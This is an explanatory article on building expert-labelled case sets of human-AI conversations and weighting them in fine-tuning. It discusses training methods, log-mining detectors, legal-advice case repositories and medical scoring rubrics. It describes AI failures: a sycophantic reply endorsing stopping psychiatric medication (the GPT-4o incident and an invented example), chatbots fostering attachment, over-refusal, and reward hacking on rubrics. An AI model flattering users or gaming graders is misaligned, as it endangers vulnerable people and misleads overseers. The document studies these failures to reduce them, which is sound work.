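# Expert-curated case sets of human-AI interactions and the effect of up-weighting them in fine-tuning

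## What a curated case set is and how it enters training

A curated case set is a collection of human-AI interactions in which experts have labelled the responses as good practice or failure. Developers can use such a set to fine-tune a language model, which means training an already fluent model further so that it behaves in a particular way. Difficult conversations make up a tiny part of the available material, so some teams also up-weight them, giving each case more influence on training than its share of the data would.

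### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer takes a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the quantity that training lowers, averaged over texts x, is

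$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the text, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the token that came next. Tokens given a lower probability add more to the sum, about 0.69 at probability 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is good or bad. A model trained only this way reproduces the patterns in its training data, often including misinformation and toxicity, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out.

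Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining, but on different text. The developer supplies prompts with the responses a good assistant would give, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. The loss often counts only the response tokens, while the user's words serve as context. This method can show a model what to write, but it has no direct way to show what to avoid.

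Preference training fills that gap with pairs of responses to the same prompt. People, or sometimes another model, mark the better response in each pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to give each response a single score. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the difference between two scores has to predict how often people prefer one response to the other. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. *Large Language Models* (2026) lists the absence of a separate reward model as DPO's main difference from RLHF.

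Reinforcement learning in general does not need a response written in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, so a developer who runs this stage is already deciding which signals should count for more.

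A case set has to enter in the later stages of training to have any visible effect, because pretraining uses so much text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the Olmo 3 family of models with all its training data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A thousand cases of a thousand tokens each would make up roughly one part in six million of that text. The base-model stages of the larger model took about 47 days, while supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine.

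### Cases, labels and a running example

A case is a recorded or written interaction between a person and an AI system, kept with its context because the right response is hard to judge or produce. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term, borrowing it from law and ethics. Its cases are questions people might ask an AI system where values conflict, and a complete entry must also include a judgement on which kinds of response are appropriate. The repository stays outside the model as a body of precedents, so it can serve many models. Fine-tuning on cases loses that portability, and a team that later changes a judgement has to train again.

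In an invented case, a man in his thirties takes a mood stabiliser for bipolar disorder. He has talked to the assistant most nights for two months, and has complained that the tablets leave him flat and that his appointments last ten minutes. Tonight he writes that the assistant understands him better than his doctor does, and asks it to confirm that he should stop the medication.

One response reads: "It takes courage to trust yourself. We've gone deeper into this than your doctor ever has, and if the tablets make you feel less like you, stopping is the right call." Another reads: "I can't confirm that, and I don't know you better than your doctor does. I only know what you've typed here. Feeling flat is a real problem and worth fixing, but stopping suddenly can bring the illness back. Please speak to your doctor or a pharmacist before you change anything. Shall we write down what you want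 to tell them?"

A psychiatrist marks the first response as a failure because the AI endorses a medical decision without any examination and accepts the claim that it should replace the doctor. She marks the second as good practice because the AI declines to do either, treats the side effect as real, and directs the user back to someone who can change the prescription. She adds that warmth played no part in her verdict, and that a cold response confirming the plan would also have failed. The case is a failure example when paired with the first response and a best-practice example when paired with the second.

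Users have reported failures much like this one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed what they believed. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a person who told the chatbot about stopping medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds a second report, from a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Both accounts come from users' posts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the first.

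A case set records verdicts on specific cases rather than general rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, consists mostly of general instructions and an order of priority among them. Rules against flattery and for respecting a person's choices both apply to the man with the tablets, but neither settles how to answer him, whereas the expert's verdict does. In practice the two forms mix. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and explains that the Spec itself includes a small number of hard prompts, usually with one compliant response and one violation.

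A benchmark may contain the same kind of material, but its purpose is to produce a score. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. Most are simple everyday requests because the aim was breadth. A team building a case set for training looks for hard cases and needs responses as well as prompts.

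Unlike a curated case, a thumbs-up records only that one person liked one response, without a reason, and that person may be badly placed to judge. The man in the example would probably have approved of the failing response. OpenAI added a signal based on such ratings to its April 2025 update, and its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reaction and released the update. The episode gives some support for favouring expert judgement over ratings, but the experts had not identified sycophancy as the fault either.

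### Four places for a case

The simplest way to use the example is as a *demonstration*. The conversation and the good response go into supervised fine-tuning. The failing response is left out, and so is the psychiatrist's reason, except for any part the good response expresses. Experts can write such responses from scratch. OpenAI, for example, asked a group of more than 170 clinicians to write ideal responses, among other tasks (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

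A *preference pair* keeps both responses, and training makes the good one more likely relative to the failing one. These first two uses can draw on the same examples. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) trains models with DPO on preference pairs (1,211 for one Llama model) and, as a control, runs supervised fine-tuning on the same examples with the rejected responses removed and the other settings unchanged. Comparing the two isolates what the failing responses contribute.

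When a case serves as a *grading guide*, training mainly uses the expert's reason. The psychiatrist's note becomes a criterion. A response passes if it declines to confirm the decision and points to someone who can change the prescription, and it fails if it endorses stopping, however gently. During reinforcement learning, a second model applies the criterion to new responses. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a small therapy chatbot this way, using another model to score its conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated patient. To check the result, two annotators trained in cognitive behavioural therapy rated 20 dialogues per condition without knowing which model had produced them. They used the same rating scale and safety categories as the project's benchmark for its judge. Twenty dialogues is a small sample, but without a check like this, higher scores might only mean that the chatbot had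 learned what the grading model rewards.

Finally, the team can keep the case out of training and use it as a *held-out test*, giving the trained model the man's message and grading its response. In Guo and Wolfe's procedure, which is typical, a grading model scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response passes only if the median is 6 or 7. The test is fair only if training excludes both the case and its close variants, since a model trained on ten rewritings of the medication case has in effect seen the original.

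Training and evaluation may share a standard even when they use different conversations. OpenAI used its taxonomies, which are written guides to sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired responses, both to teach the model and to track its performance. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, automated grading scored the updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance, against 50% for the previous version. This is good evidence that the model learned to follow the guide, but weaker evidence that the guide is right. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on such conversations and found 42% fewer undesired answers, a smaller improvement against a different baseline.

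### The argument for extra weight

The case for up-weighting begins with rarity. OpenAI estimates that about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Training data that mirrored ordinary use would hold about three such messages in every ten thousand, too few to pull against everything else the model learns about being agreeable. Extra weight corrects for this, and the correction is worth making if five premises hold:

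1. The cases represent the failures that matter.
2. The labels are right.
3. The model learns the intended lesson and not a surface feature of the examples.
4. The lesson transfers to situations outside the case set and lasts through later training.
5. The weight needed does not damage other behaviour.

Giving curated cases more weight in fine-tuning strengthens whatever they contain. If the cases are the wrong ones or their labels are mistaken, more weight makes the result worse.

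A team can easily assume that its case set is representative, but this is hard to check, and the team cannot up-weight a case it never thought to collect. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was researching problems related to sycophancy, but its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy itself. Even clinicians disagree about how to label a fair number of responses, so some of the labels that receive extra weight will be ones that other experts would reject.

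A model may learn surface features from a case set because many rules fit the same examples. It could learn from the medication case not to stand in for a doctor, or it could learn to recommend a doctor whenever the word "medication" appears, even to a man who only asks whether to take his tablet with food. The best reason to take this risk seriously comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically, in scenarios much like those of the test. Misaligned behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, so the number of correct examples cannot account for the difference. The result may not carry over exactly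 to responses from human experts, because models wrote and filtered these transcripts.

The same work supports the premise about transfer. On tests where the AI itself has to act, training on only 3 million tokens in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice did as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those tests. A small set that generalizes this well needs little extra weight, whereas teams are tempted to keep increasing the weight of a set whose lessons stay close to its examples.

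Too much influence also causes problems, and the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* names one of them. Suppose the man writes back that his doctor has now told him to come off the drug over six weeks. The assistant should take that into account. A model trained heavily against giving in to users may keep resisting, and so discourage him from following the advice of the doctor that the training was meant to send him back to.

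No published experiment appears to vary the weight of an expert-labelled set that contains both good and failing responses. A direct test would train the same model several times, changing only the case set's share of training, and test each version on held-out cases and ordinary requests. Some existing work uses similar methods. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes multiplying the loss on each example by a quality weight between 0 and 1, so that poor examples count for less, but the data are general instructions. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) changes the proportions of whole domains, including safety, and compares the results by validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-back text. Validation loss can improve while the model still gives users wrong answers.

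*Fully Open Meditron* (2026) removes whole components from a clinical training mix. Without the questions derived from medical guidelines, average exam accuracy rose slightly, from 53.77 to 54.34, and open-ended clinical quality hardly changed. Without the curated exam questions, the open-ended score dropped from 79.6 to 73.4. Few people would have guessed that exam questions did more for open-ended answers than guideline questions did, so intuition about what a component contributes may be unreliable. These removals only compare a weight of zero with the usual weight, so they don't show what five or ten times the usual weight would do.

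The available evidence therefore tests the premises separately, on different models and with different kinds of label. Support for each premise would not be enough to support the whole argument, because they must all hold at the same training weight. The share of training that produced a lasting lesson in one study may be larger than the share that left other behaviour intact in another.

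## How cases are found and selected

A team can only label the cases it finds, and every way of finding them favours some failures over others. Users report the mistakes they notice, and testers find the ones they look for. Whether the cases represent the failures that matter therefore depends on how the team searched. A failure can matter because it is common or because it does great harm, so a rare but dangerous failure may deserve many cases. The team needs to know roughly how rare the failure is to make that choice deliberately.

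### Complaints and silent failures

Complaints take the least effort to collect, because users find the cases themselves. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives an idea of how much complaints miss. It draws on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

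Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations, after some exclusions, and had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge them. It found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. In 12%, the user did react, for example by correcting the AI, showing frustration or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user caught some problems and missed others.

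A set built from complaints could therefore include at most about a fifth of the failures. The real share is probably lower, because some people rephrase their question instead of complaining.

Potts and Sudhof sort the silent failures into eight recurring types. The most common is the *walkaway*, in which the user simply stops with the goal unmet. In a *silent mismatch* the AI gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask, and in a *confidence trap* it states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Four more types mostly need a longer conversation:

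- *drift*: the conversation loses touch with what the user wanted
- *death spiral*: the AI keeps producing an answer that the user has already corrected
- *contradiction unravel*: the AI reverses an earlier statement without admitting it
- *partial recovery*: a correction repairs only some of the damage

The eighth type, the *mystery failure*, is a catch-all that turned up in only ten conversations. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the judging model was instructed to use the catch-all sparingly and to prefer a specific type if one fitted even partially.

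The way the model reached its verdicts also affects how far to trust them. Three models first tagged the conversations with 63 possible signals, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether the conversation had failed from a short report of those tags, without reading the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it produced the most agreement. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both worked from the reports, they agreed on 94% of the failure verdicts, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When the two models read the conversations directly, their kappa was 0.62.

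The researchers read samples themselves to work out the definitions, but the published agreement figures compare models with each other, not with people. Two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even where the summary is wrong, and the average kappa for individual signals about the AI's behaviour was only 0.47. The proportions are believable as a rough picture, but the labels are not reliable enough to treat a single flagged conversation as an expert-labelled failure.

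The 79% figure is also weak because the user wrote only one message in 63% of the sample, so those transcripts could not show a reaction. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share falls to 50%. The 50% figure is the better guide to what complaints miss, because those users stayed long enough to object.

Relying on complaints also over-represents some subjects. Of the ten most common domains in the sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Programmers can run the code and see that it breaks, and they tend to say so, while someone who receives bad medical or legal advice may not find out for months, or ever.

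Logs also have gaps, some caused by sensible cleaning. Potts and Sudhof removed conversations that opened with an immediate refusal and those that WildChat had tagged as adversarial or explicit. A training set cleaned the same way would contain hardly any over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. People who know that researchers will publish their chats may also hold back the most private ones.

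Logs also go out of date. When newer models answered 2,000 single-message conversations, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was nearly guaranteed because no user saw the new answers. The mix of failures also changed. The signal for wandering off topic appeared in 74 of the original answers and in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while the signal for giving more than the user asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. A team that up-weighted cases from the old logs would be training against some faults that the current model no longer has.

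### Searching logs for rare cases

A team that doesn't want to wait for complaints can run a detector over the logs. The difficulty is that almost everything in a log is irrelevant. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is relevant, and the detector flags 99% of relevant messages (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (its specificity). A million messages contain 100 relevant ones, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 messages. The share of flagged messages that are relevant is

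$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

In general, with a fraction p of relevant messages, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

A reader would throw away about a hundred flagged messages for each one worth keeping. A team that only counted the flags would conclude that 1% of messages are relevant, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01% in this example. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Even at that rate, only about 2.9% of the flags would be right.

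A second detector can remove most of the irrelevant messages that the first one flagged, provided the two make independent mistakes. With the same accuracy as the first, it would leave about 98 relevant and 100 irrelevant messages, and a third would leave about 97 and 1. But language models trained on similar text often misclassify the same messages, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Every stage also loses some relevant cases, and three stages that each catch 80% of them keep only about half.

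Missed cases are much harder to notice than false alarms. If the detector in the example caught only half of the relevant messages, 50 would remain among roughly 990,000 unflagged ones. A random check of 1,000 unflagged messages would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of them.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a cascade of this kind on a later, larger release of WildChat to build a benchmark rather than a training set. Huang, Zhu and colleagues wanted real messages that lead chatbots to pose as human, foster attachment or prolong a conversation for no benefit to the user. Listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists helped define the prohibited behaviours. A judge can check for ten of these in a single reply, including flattery, invented personal details and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

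| Stage | Left after it |
|---|---|
| Public WildChat release | about 3.2 million |
| English only, duplicates removed | 1,442,077 |
| Casual conversation, as judged by a small open model | 560,969 |
| A prohibited behaviour in the reply, as judged by the small model, then GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,047 |
| Repeated and very similar messages merged or removed | 368 |
| Manual review | 322 |

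Running the cheap models first keeps costs down, since the expensive model only processes the messages they pass. But it also lets the weakest model exclude any message, and no better model checks the ones it wrongly discards.

The 1,047 candidates are about 1 in 1,400 of the English conversations. This ratio doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT behaved in these ways, because the filter for casual conversation removed other kinds of exchange, including requests for information, programming and role play. It might well remove a conversation in which someone asks a factual question about medication, even though the reply could still flatter them or foster dependence.

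The source also limits which behaviours the search can find. Huang and colleagues had planned to cover chatbots that propose a new channel of communication, such as a voice call, without being asked, but they found no example and dropped the item. Such proposals are unlikely in a free text chat run for research, so their absence there is little evidence about companion apps.

The main set also judges only the reply to a person's first message, whereas much of the medication case's difficulty comes from two months of nightly conversation. To see how much this leaves out, the researchers continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with a language model playing the user. When the first reply had avoided a behaviour that the conversation was supposed to test, the chatbot showed that behaviour later in 45.9% of instances. The researchers then searched WildChat again for conversations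 of two to five turns that began well and went wrong, and found 229, all far shorter than the history behind the medication case.

The judging is better supported here than in the study of invisible failures. Six people labelled a sample of replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time, while they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In a second sample, spread evenly over the behaviours, agreement was 82.2% overall but only 70% for flattery. Both checks used replies to messages already in the benchmark, so they test the verdicts on what the search found but don't measure how much it missed.

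### Forums, experts and written variants

The Case Repositories project started from questions that people ask each other. Feng and colleagues gathered 33 seed cases about legal advice, from which they would write variants. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles. Others came from the practice of an attorney on the team, according to *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the same workshops. The team chose cases that differed in what the user wanted, who else the outcome would affect and how much damage could result.

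This choice didn't depend on whether any model had failed on the question, so the seeds are not tied to one system's weaknesses. But forum posts have their own slant, because people write them for strangers who may know the law, often in a single long post. They also cannot show how a conversation with an AI goes wrong over several turns. Cases from an attorney's practice can supply serious situations that rarely appear in public, but they only cover people who reached a lawyer.

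In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game with millions of players across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The game is free and earns money from in-game purchases, advertising and the sale of user data.

In August 2023 the team discussed the seeds with 20 legal experts in small online workshops. Feng and colleagues report six workshops, while Cheong and colleagues report seven. In the more detailed account, each expert saw 20 of the 33 cases and picked two to four. They had 10 to 15 minutes to decide what kind of reply would be appropriate and which considerations settled it, then about half an hour for discussion. That makes 40 to 80 individual readings in total. Because the experts chose which cases to read, some cases probably got several readings and others none.

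The project calls these considerations *dimensions*. For the mobile game, the experts named five:

- where the company operates, since some states have privacy laws
- whether its advertising partners also collect data
- whether any players are minors
- what kind of data it collects
- how its terms of service are worded

Cheong and colleagues identify 25 dimensions across the cases, covering the user, the query, the AI's abilities and the effects on other people. Identifying these dimensions is the strongest part of the process because it records which facts would change an expert's answer, information that logs and complaints don't contain.

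Next, GPT-4 writes variants of a seed case, given one dimension to vary and the number of variants to produce. For the mobile game, it was asked for three variants with the advertising partners as the dimension. It wrote one in which the partners collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they collect data and share it with the company. A lawyer might answer each differently, so the three together can show a distinction that the seed alone cannot.

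This method produces only a small share of the possible cases. Three variants on each of five dimensions make 15 cases, while combining three values across all five dimensions would make 243. A version in which both the partners share data and many of the players are children would raise the most serious privacy questions, but it appears only if someone takes one variant and changes a second dimension.

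GPT-4 also made the user's question more specific, which it was not supposed to do. In the seed case, the owner asks an open question about legal strategy, and a good reply has to bring up privacy law unprompted. All three variants end by asking specifically about data protection or privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. They are easier than the original because the user now knows what to ask about. A case set made up mostly of such variants would give a model little practice at noticing what a layperson has left out.

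Laypeople leave out many relevant facts when they describe a legal problem. The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the project's own account of the workshops, gives an example from one of the experts. Someone charged with drunk driving may be in the United States under DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some people who arrived as children. A conviction could lead to deportation, which would change the approach to a plea bargain, yet a person asking a chatbot about the charge might never mention their status. The experts thought it unrealistic to expect a chatbot to ask about DACA every time. They wanted it to admit that missing facts could change the answer, and most favoured having it ask follow-up questions.

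In the final step, members of the public, recruited as crowd workers, see a case with five types of response: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer that cites relevant facts, and a follow-up question. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit variants that make no sense. Feng and colleagues describe this step but report no ratings, so the design is still untested.

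The editing step in that design could work against the purpose of a training set. Feng and colleagues regard cases that lack key details as weak precedents, and editing is partly meant to repair them. But a follow-up question is the right response to such cases, so a team that repaired them all would remove the best examples of when to ask.

The response types are also dated. The team derived them from the behaviour of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two of the five give no answer at all. Cheong and colleagues had to write some of the more specific sample answers themselves, with the help of prompting tricks, because the models then tended to refuse. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) examines 23 chatbots dating from 2023 onwards and describes a shift from avoiding legal advice to providing it. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found,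 among other faults, that the chatbots failed to draw out relevant facts. The experts' concern about missing facts is therefore more relevant now than the attention to refusals, and a team reusing the 2023 cases would need new failing responses for them.

Huang and colleagues also used machine-written variants, but to enlarge their set. Their 322 real messages were too few, so they had models rewrite messages that had almost qualified and added 647 of these rewrites, for a total of 969. They kept a rewrite only if a chatbot's reply to it showed the target behaviour and a judging model did not rank it as the least human of four messages.

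Seven people then tried to pick the real message out of pairs and succeeded only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the rewrites seem to differ from real messages in a way that people mistake for a sign of human writing, although Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell the two apart. The topics differ too, with casual small talk making up 47.8% of the real messages and personal development 45.7% of the rewritten ones. The choice of rewriting model also affected the results. Chatbots failed 40.4% of the checks on messages rewritten by GPT-5.4 and 49.4% on those rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

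Variants of a seed case are useful for teaching a distinction an expert has identified, but they are poor evidence of what people ask. Ten variants of one seed are also worth much less than ten separate cases.

### Choosing cases because a model fails on them

Teams that deliberately test a model often keep only the prompts on which it fails, since the model has less to learn from cases it already handles well. Testers can also bring out behaviour too rare to look for in logs. Huang and colleagues cite work by Chowdhury and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that elicit rare harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have a human body.

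A set made only of failures cannot show how common any behaviour is, because the team threw the successes away. The set also depends on which model produced the failures, as the 229 longer conversations in *EUDAIMONIA* show clearly. Each conversation comes with checks, which are behaviours that a good reply must avoid. The researchers took 273 checks from ChatGPT's failures in WildChat. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answer the same conversations, and added 455 checks for the new failures.

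GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the ChatGPT model that wrote the original replies, failed 59.0% of the checks drawn from ChatGPT's failures but only 24.6% of the added checks. Claude Opus 5.5's failure rates were much closer, at 45.4% and 40.9%. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o would rank eighth on the first group of checks and second on the other, so its rank depends on how the checks were chosen.

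The added checks also changed how important each kind of failure appeared. Tactics for prolonging the conversation made up 46% of the checks taken from ChatGPT's failures, and imitation of casual human speech made up 3%. With the added checks, the shares were 26% and 21%. A team that had looked only at ChatGPT's failures could reasonably have treated imitation of human speech as minor, although Claude Opus 4.6 failed 86% of the checks for it.

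Chance also distorts the selection, because a model can answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. One run produces about 100 failures, which the team collects as its hard cases. A second run on those 100 would produce only about ten failures, so the model would seem to have improved without any training. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the team therefore has to rerun the old model on the selected cases and compare the new model with that second run.

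Selecting cases where the model fails also excludes similar, easier questions that it already handles well. For example, the model may answer correctly when the man in the medication case asks whether to take his tablet with food. That question is then left out of the set, and every remaining mention of medication calls for caution.

Having several models answer each case, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces the dependence on one system, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. To estimate that, a team needs a random sample of ordinary conversations alongside the selected ones, with a record of how each case entered the set. If the team keeps every flagged message and one in a thousand of the rest, it can count each unflagged message it kept as a thousand when estimating rates.

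Random sampling works well for common failures but badly for the rarest. If a failure occurs in 1 message in 10,000, a random sample needs about 100,000 messages to include ten examples. Few teams could pay experts to read that many, and an automated judge with 99% specificity would produce about a thousand false alarms alongside the ten real cases. For failures this rare, the number of cases and their weight will have to depend mostly on how much harm experts think the failures do.

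## How experts sort and label responses

After a team collects its cases, experts judge the responses, and training can use only what they record. The second premise of the argument is that these labels are correct. One test is how often a second expert gives the same label. Agreement depends heavily on what the team asks experts to record.

### Five kinds of label

In the medication case, a psychiatrist could label the reply that endorsed the man's plan to stop his tablets in several ways:

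| Label | What she would record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Bad |
| Grade | 1 out of 5 |
| Failure mode | Endorses a medical decision; accepts the role of the doctor |
| Rewritten response | A reply that declines, warns about stopping suddenly and suggests calling the doctor |
| Reason | The AI has examined nobody, and stopping suddenly can bring the illness back |

Experts can give a verdict in seconds. Rewriting a response takes them much longer, but it produces an example for the model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. An expert's reason for a verdict can become a grading criterion, and the result Kutasov and colleagues got from explained choices also supports collecting reasons.

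Suppose the assistant had answered, "That sounds exhausting, and of course you want to feel like yourself again. Medication is such a personal decision, and I can't make it for you. Whatever happens, I'm here every night." This reply is kind but evasive. It doesn't warn him about stopping, and it promises nightly company to someone who already relies on the chatbot too much. The psychiatrist's criterion doesn't cover it, because the reply neither endorses stopping nor refers him to someone who can change the prescription.

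If the team has to label the evasive reply either good or bad, a good label makes it an example for the model to copy, and a bad label treats it as the same kind of mistake as telling him to stop. A graded scale avoids both problems. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tests a safety evaluation called VERA-MH, whose ratings include "Best Practice", "Suboptimal" and "High Potential for Harm". The evasive reply fits "Suboptimal".

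The team has to be careful when it turns grades into preference pairs. Pairing the good reply with the evasive one teaches the model to give the warning and the referral. But when the evasive reply is paired with the endorsement, the evasive reply becomes the preferred one, and many such pairs could teach the model to be vague.

Editing a faulty response can isolate the fault more precisely than writing a new one. If a psychiatrist repairs an evasive reply by adding a warning and a suggestion to call the doctor, almost nothing else differs between the two versions. A reply written from scratch would also differ in length and tone, and the model may learn from those differences instead.

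### HealthBench and ConvoLearn

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, replaces the single verdict with a list of smaller ones. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a collection of 5,000 conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, who wrote the criteria for judging responses. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for undesirable content. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is

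$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

Suppose the medication case had four criteria: warning about stopping suddenly (+8), suggesting a doctor or pharmacist (+7), treating the flat feeling as a real problem (+5) and endorsing the plan to stop (−10). The good reply would earn all 20 points, or 100%. The evasive reply would earn only the 5 points for treating the flat feeling as a real problem, or 25%. The endorsing reply would earn the same 5 points but lose 10, for a total of −5, or −25%.

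*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reverses the penalties for its own analysis, so that a response earns points for each bad thing it avoids. This raises the total available in the example to 30 points. The evasive reply now scores 15, or 50%, and an empty reply would score 33% instead of 0. The ranking of the replies stays the same, but a team that trained on every reply scoring at least 50% would now include the evasive one. The physicians' judgements are the same under both methods, so a team needs to check how its scoring treats a response that avoids every penalty but meets few of the positive criteria.

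In *CONVOLEARN* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026), teachers wrote the examples and language models graded them. The data set is meant for training AI tutors to draw out a student's thinking instead of giving the answer. Each teacher had to demonstrate two of 21 tutoring behaviours, such as error analysis or cultural analogies, in conversations with a simulated student about Earth science. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku then rated each dialogue for effectiveness and completeness. The two models' ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.68, which doesn't show that teachers would have given the same ratings. Where the models differed by more than a point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided the rating.

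The researchers kept 1,250 of the 2,134 dialogues for fine-tuning. This quality filter also changed the mix of dialogues. Those showing cultural responsiveness fell from 9.0% of the full set to 6.3% of the selected one, because only about four in ten of them were kept, compared with nearly six in ten overall. Teachers had struggled to connect the lesson to the background of a student they knew nothing about. A quality filter can therefore remove most examples of the behaviour that is hardest to demonstrate.

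Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings by training a classifier on them and applying it to transcripts of real mathematics lessons. Its scores correlated with trained observers' scores, but the strongest correlation was 0.258, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the selected dialogues. In a blind comparison, 31 teachers rated its tutoring 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.82 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The teachers didn't rate the original Mistral-7B or a version trained on all 2,134 dialogues, so their ratings can't show how selecting dialogues affected the tutoring.

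### OpenAI's taxonomies for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 work covers three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each area has its own taxonomy. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with relationships, well-being or obligations. One conversation can fall under several taxonomies. The man with the tablets, for example, might show signs of both emotional reliance and a returning illness, and a reply could handle one well and miss the other.

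More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners each wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, gave general advice, or did more than one of these. OpenAI doesn't report how many did each task, or how much of their writing was used in training.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. The table shows their findings alongside OpenAI's automated scores and its estimates from live traffic. The third column is calculated from the second.

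| Area | Automated compliance, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant responses | Estimated fall in live traffic | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

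The automated scores improved least on suicide and self-harm, where the clinicians saw the largest improvement. These results don't contradict each other, since the baselines differ, but they are a reason not to substitute the automated scores for the clinicians' judgment.

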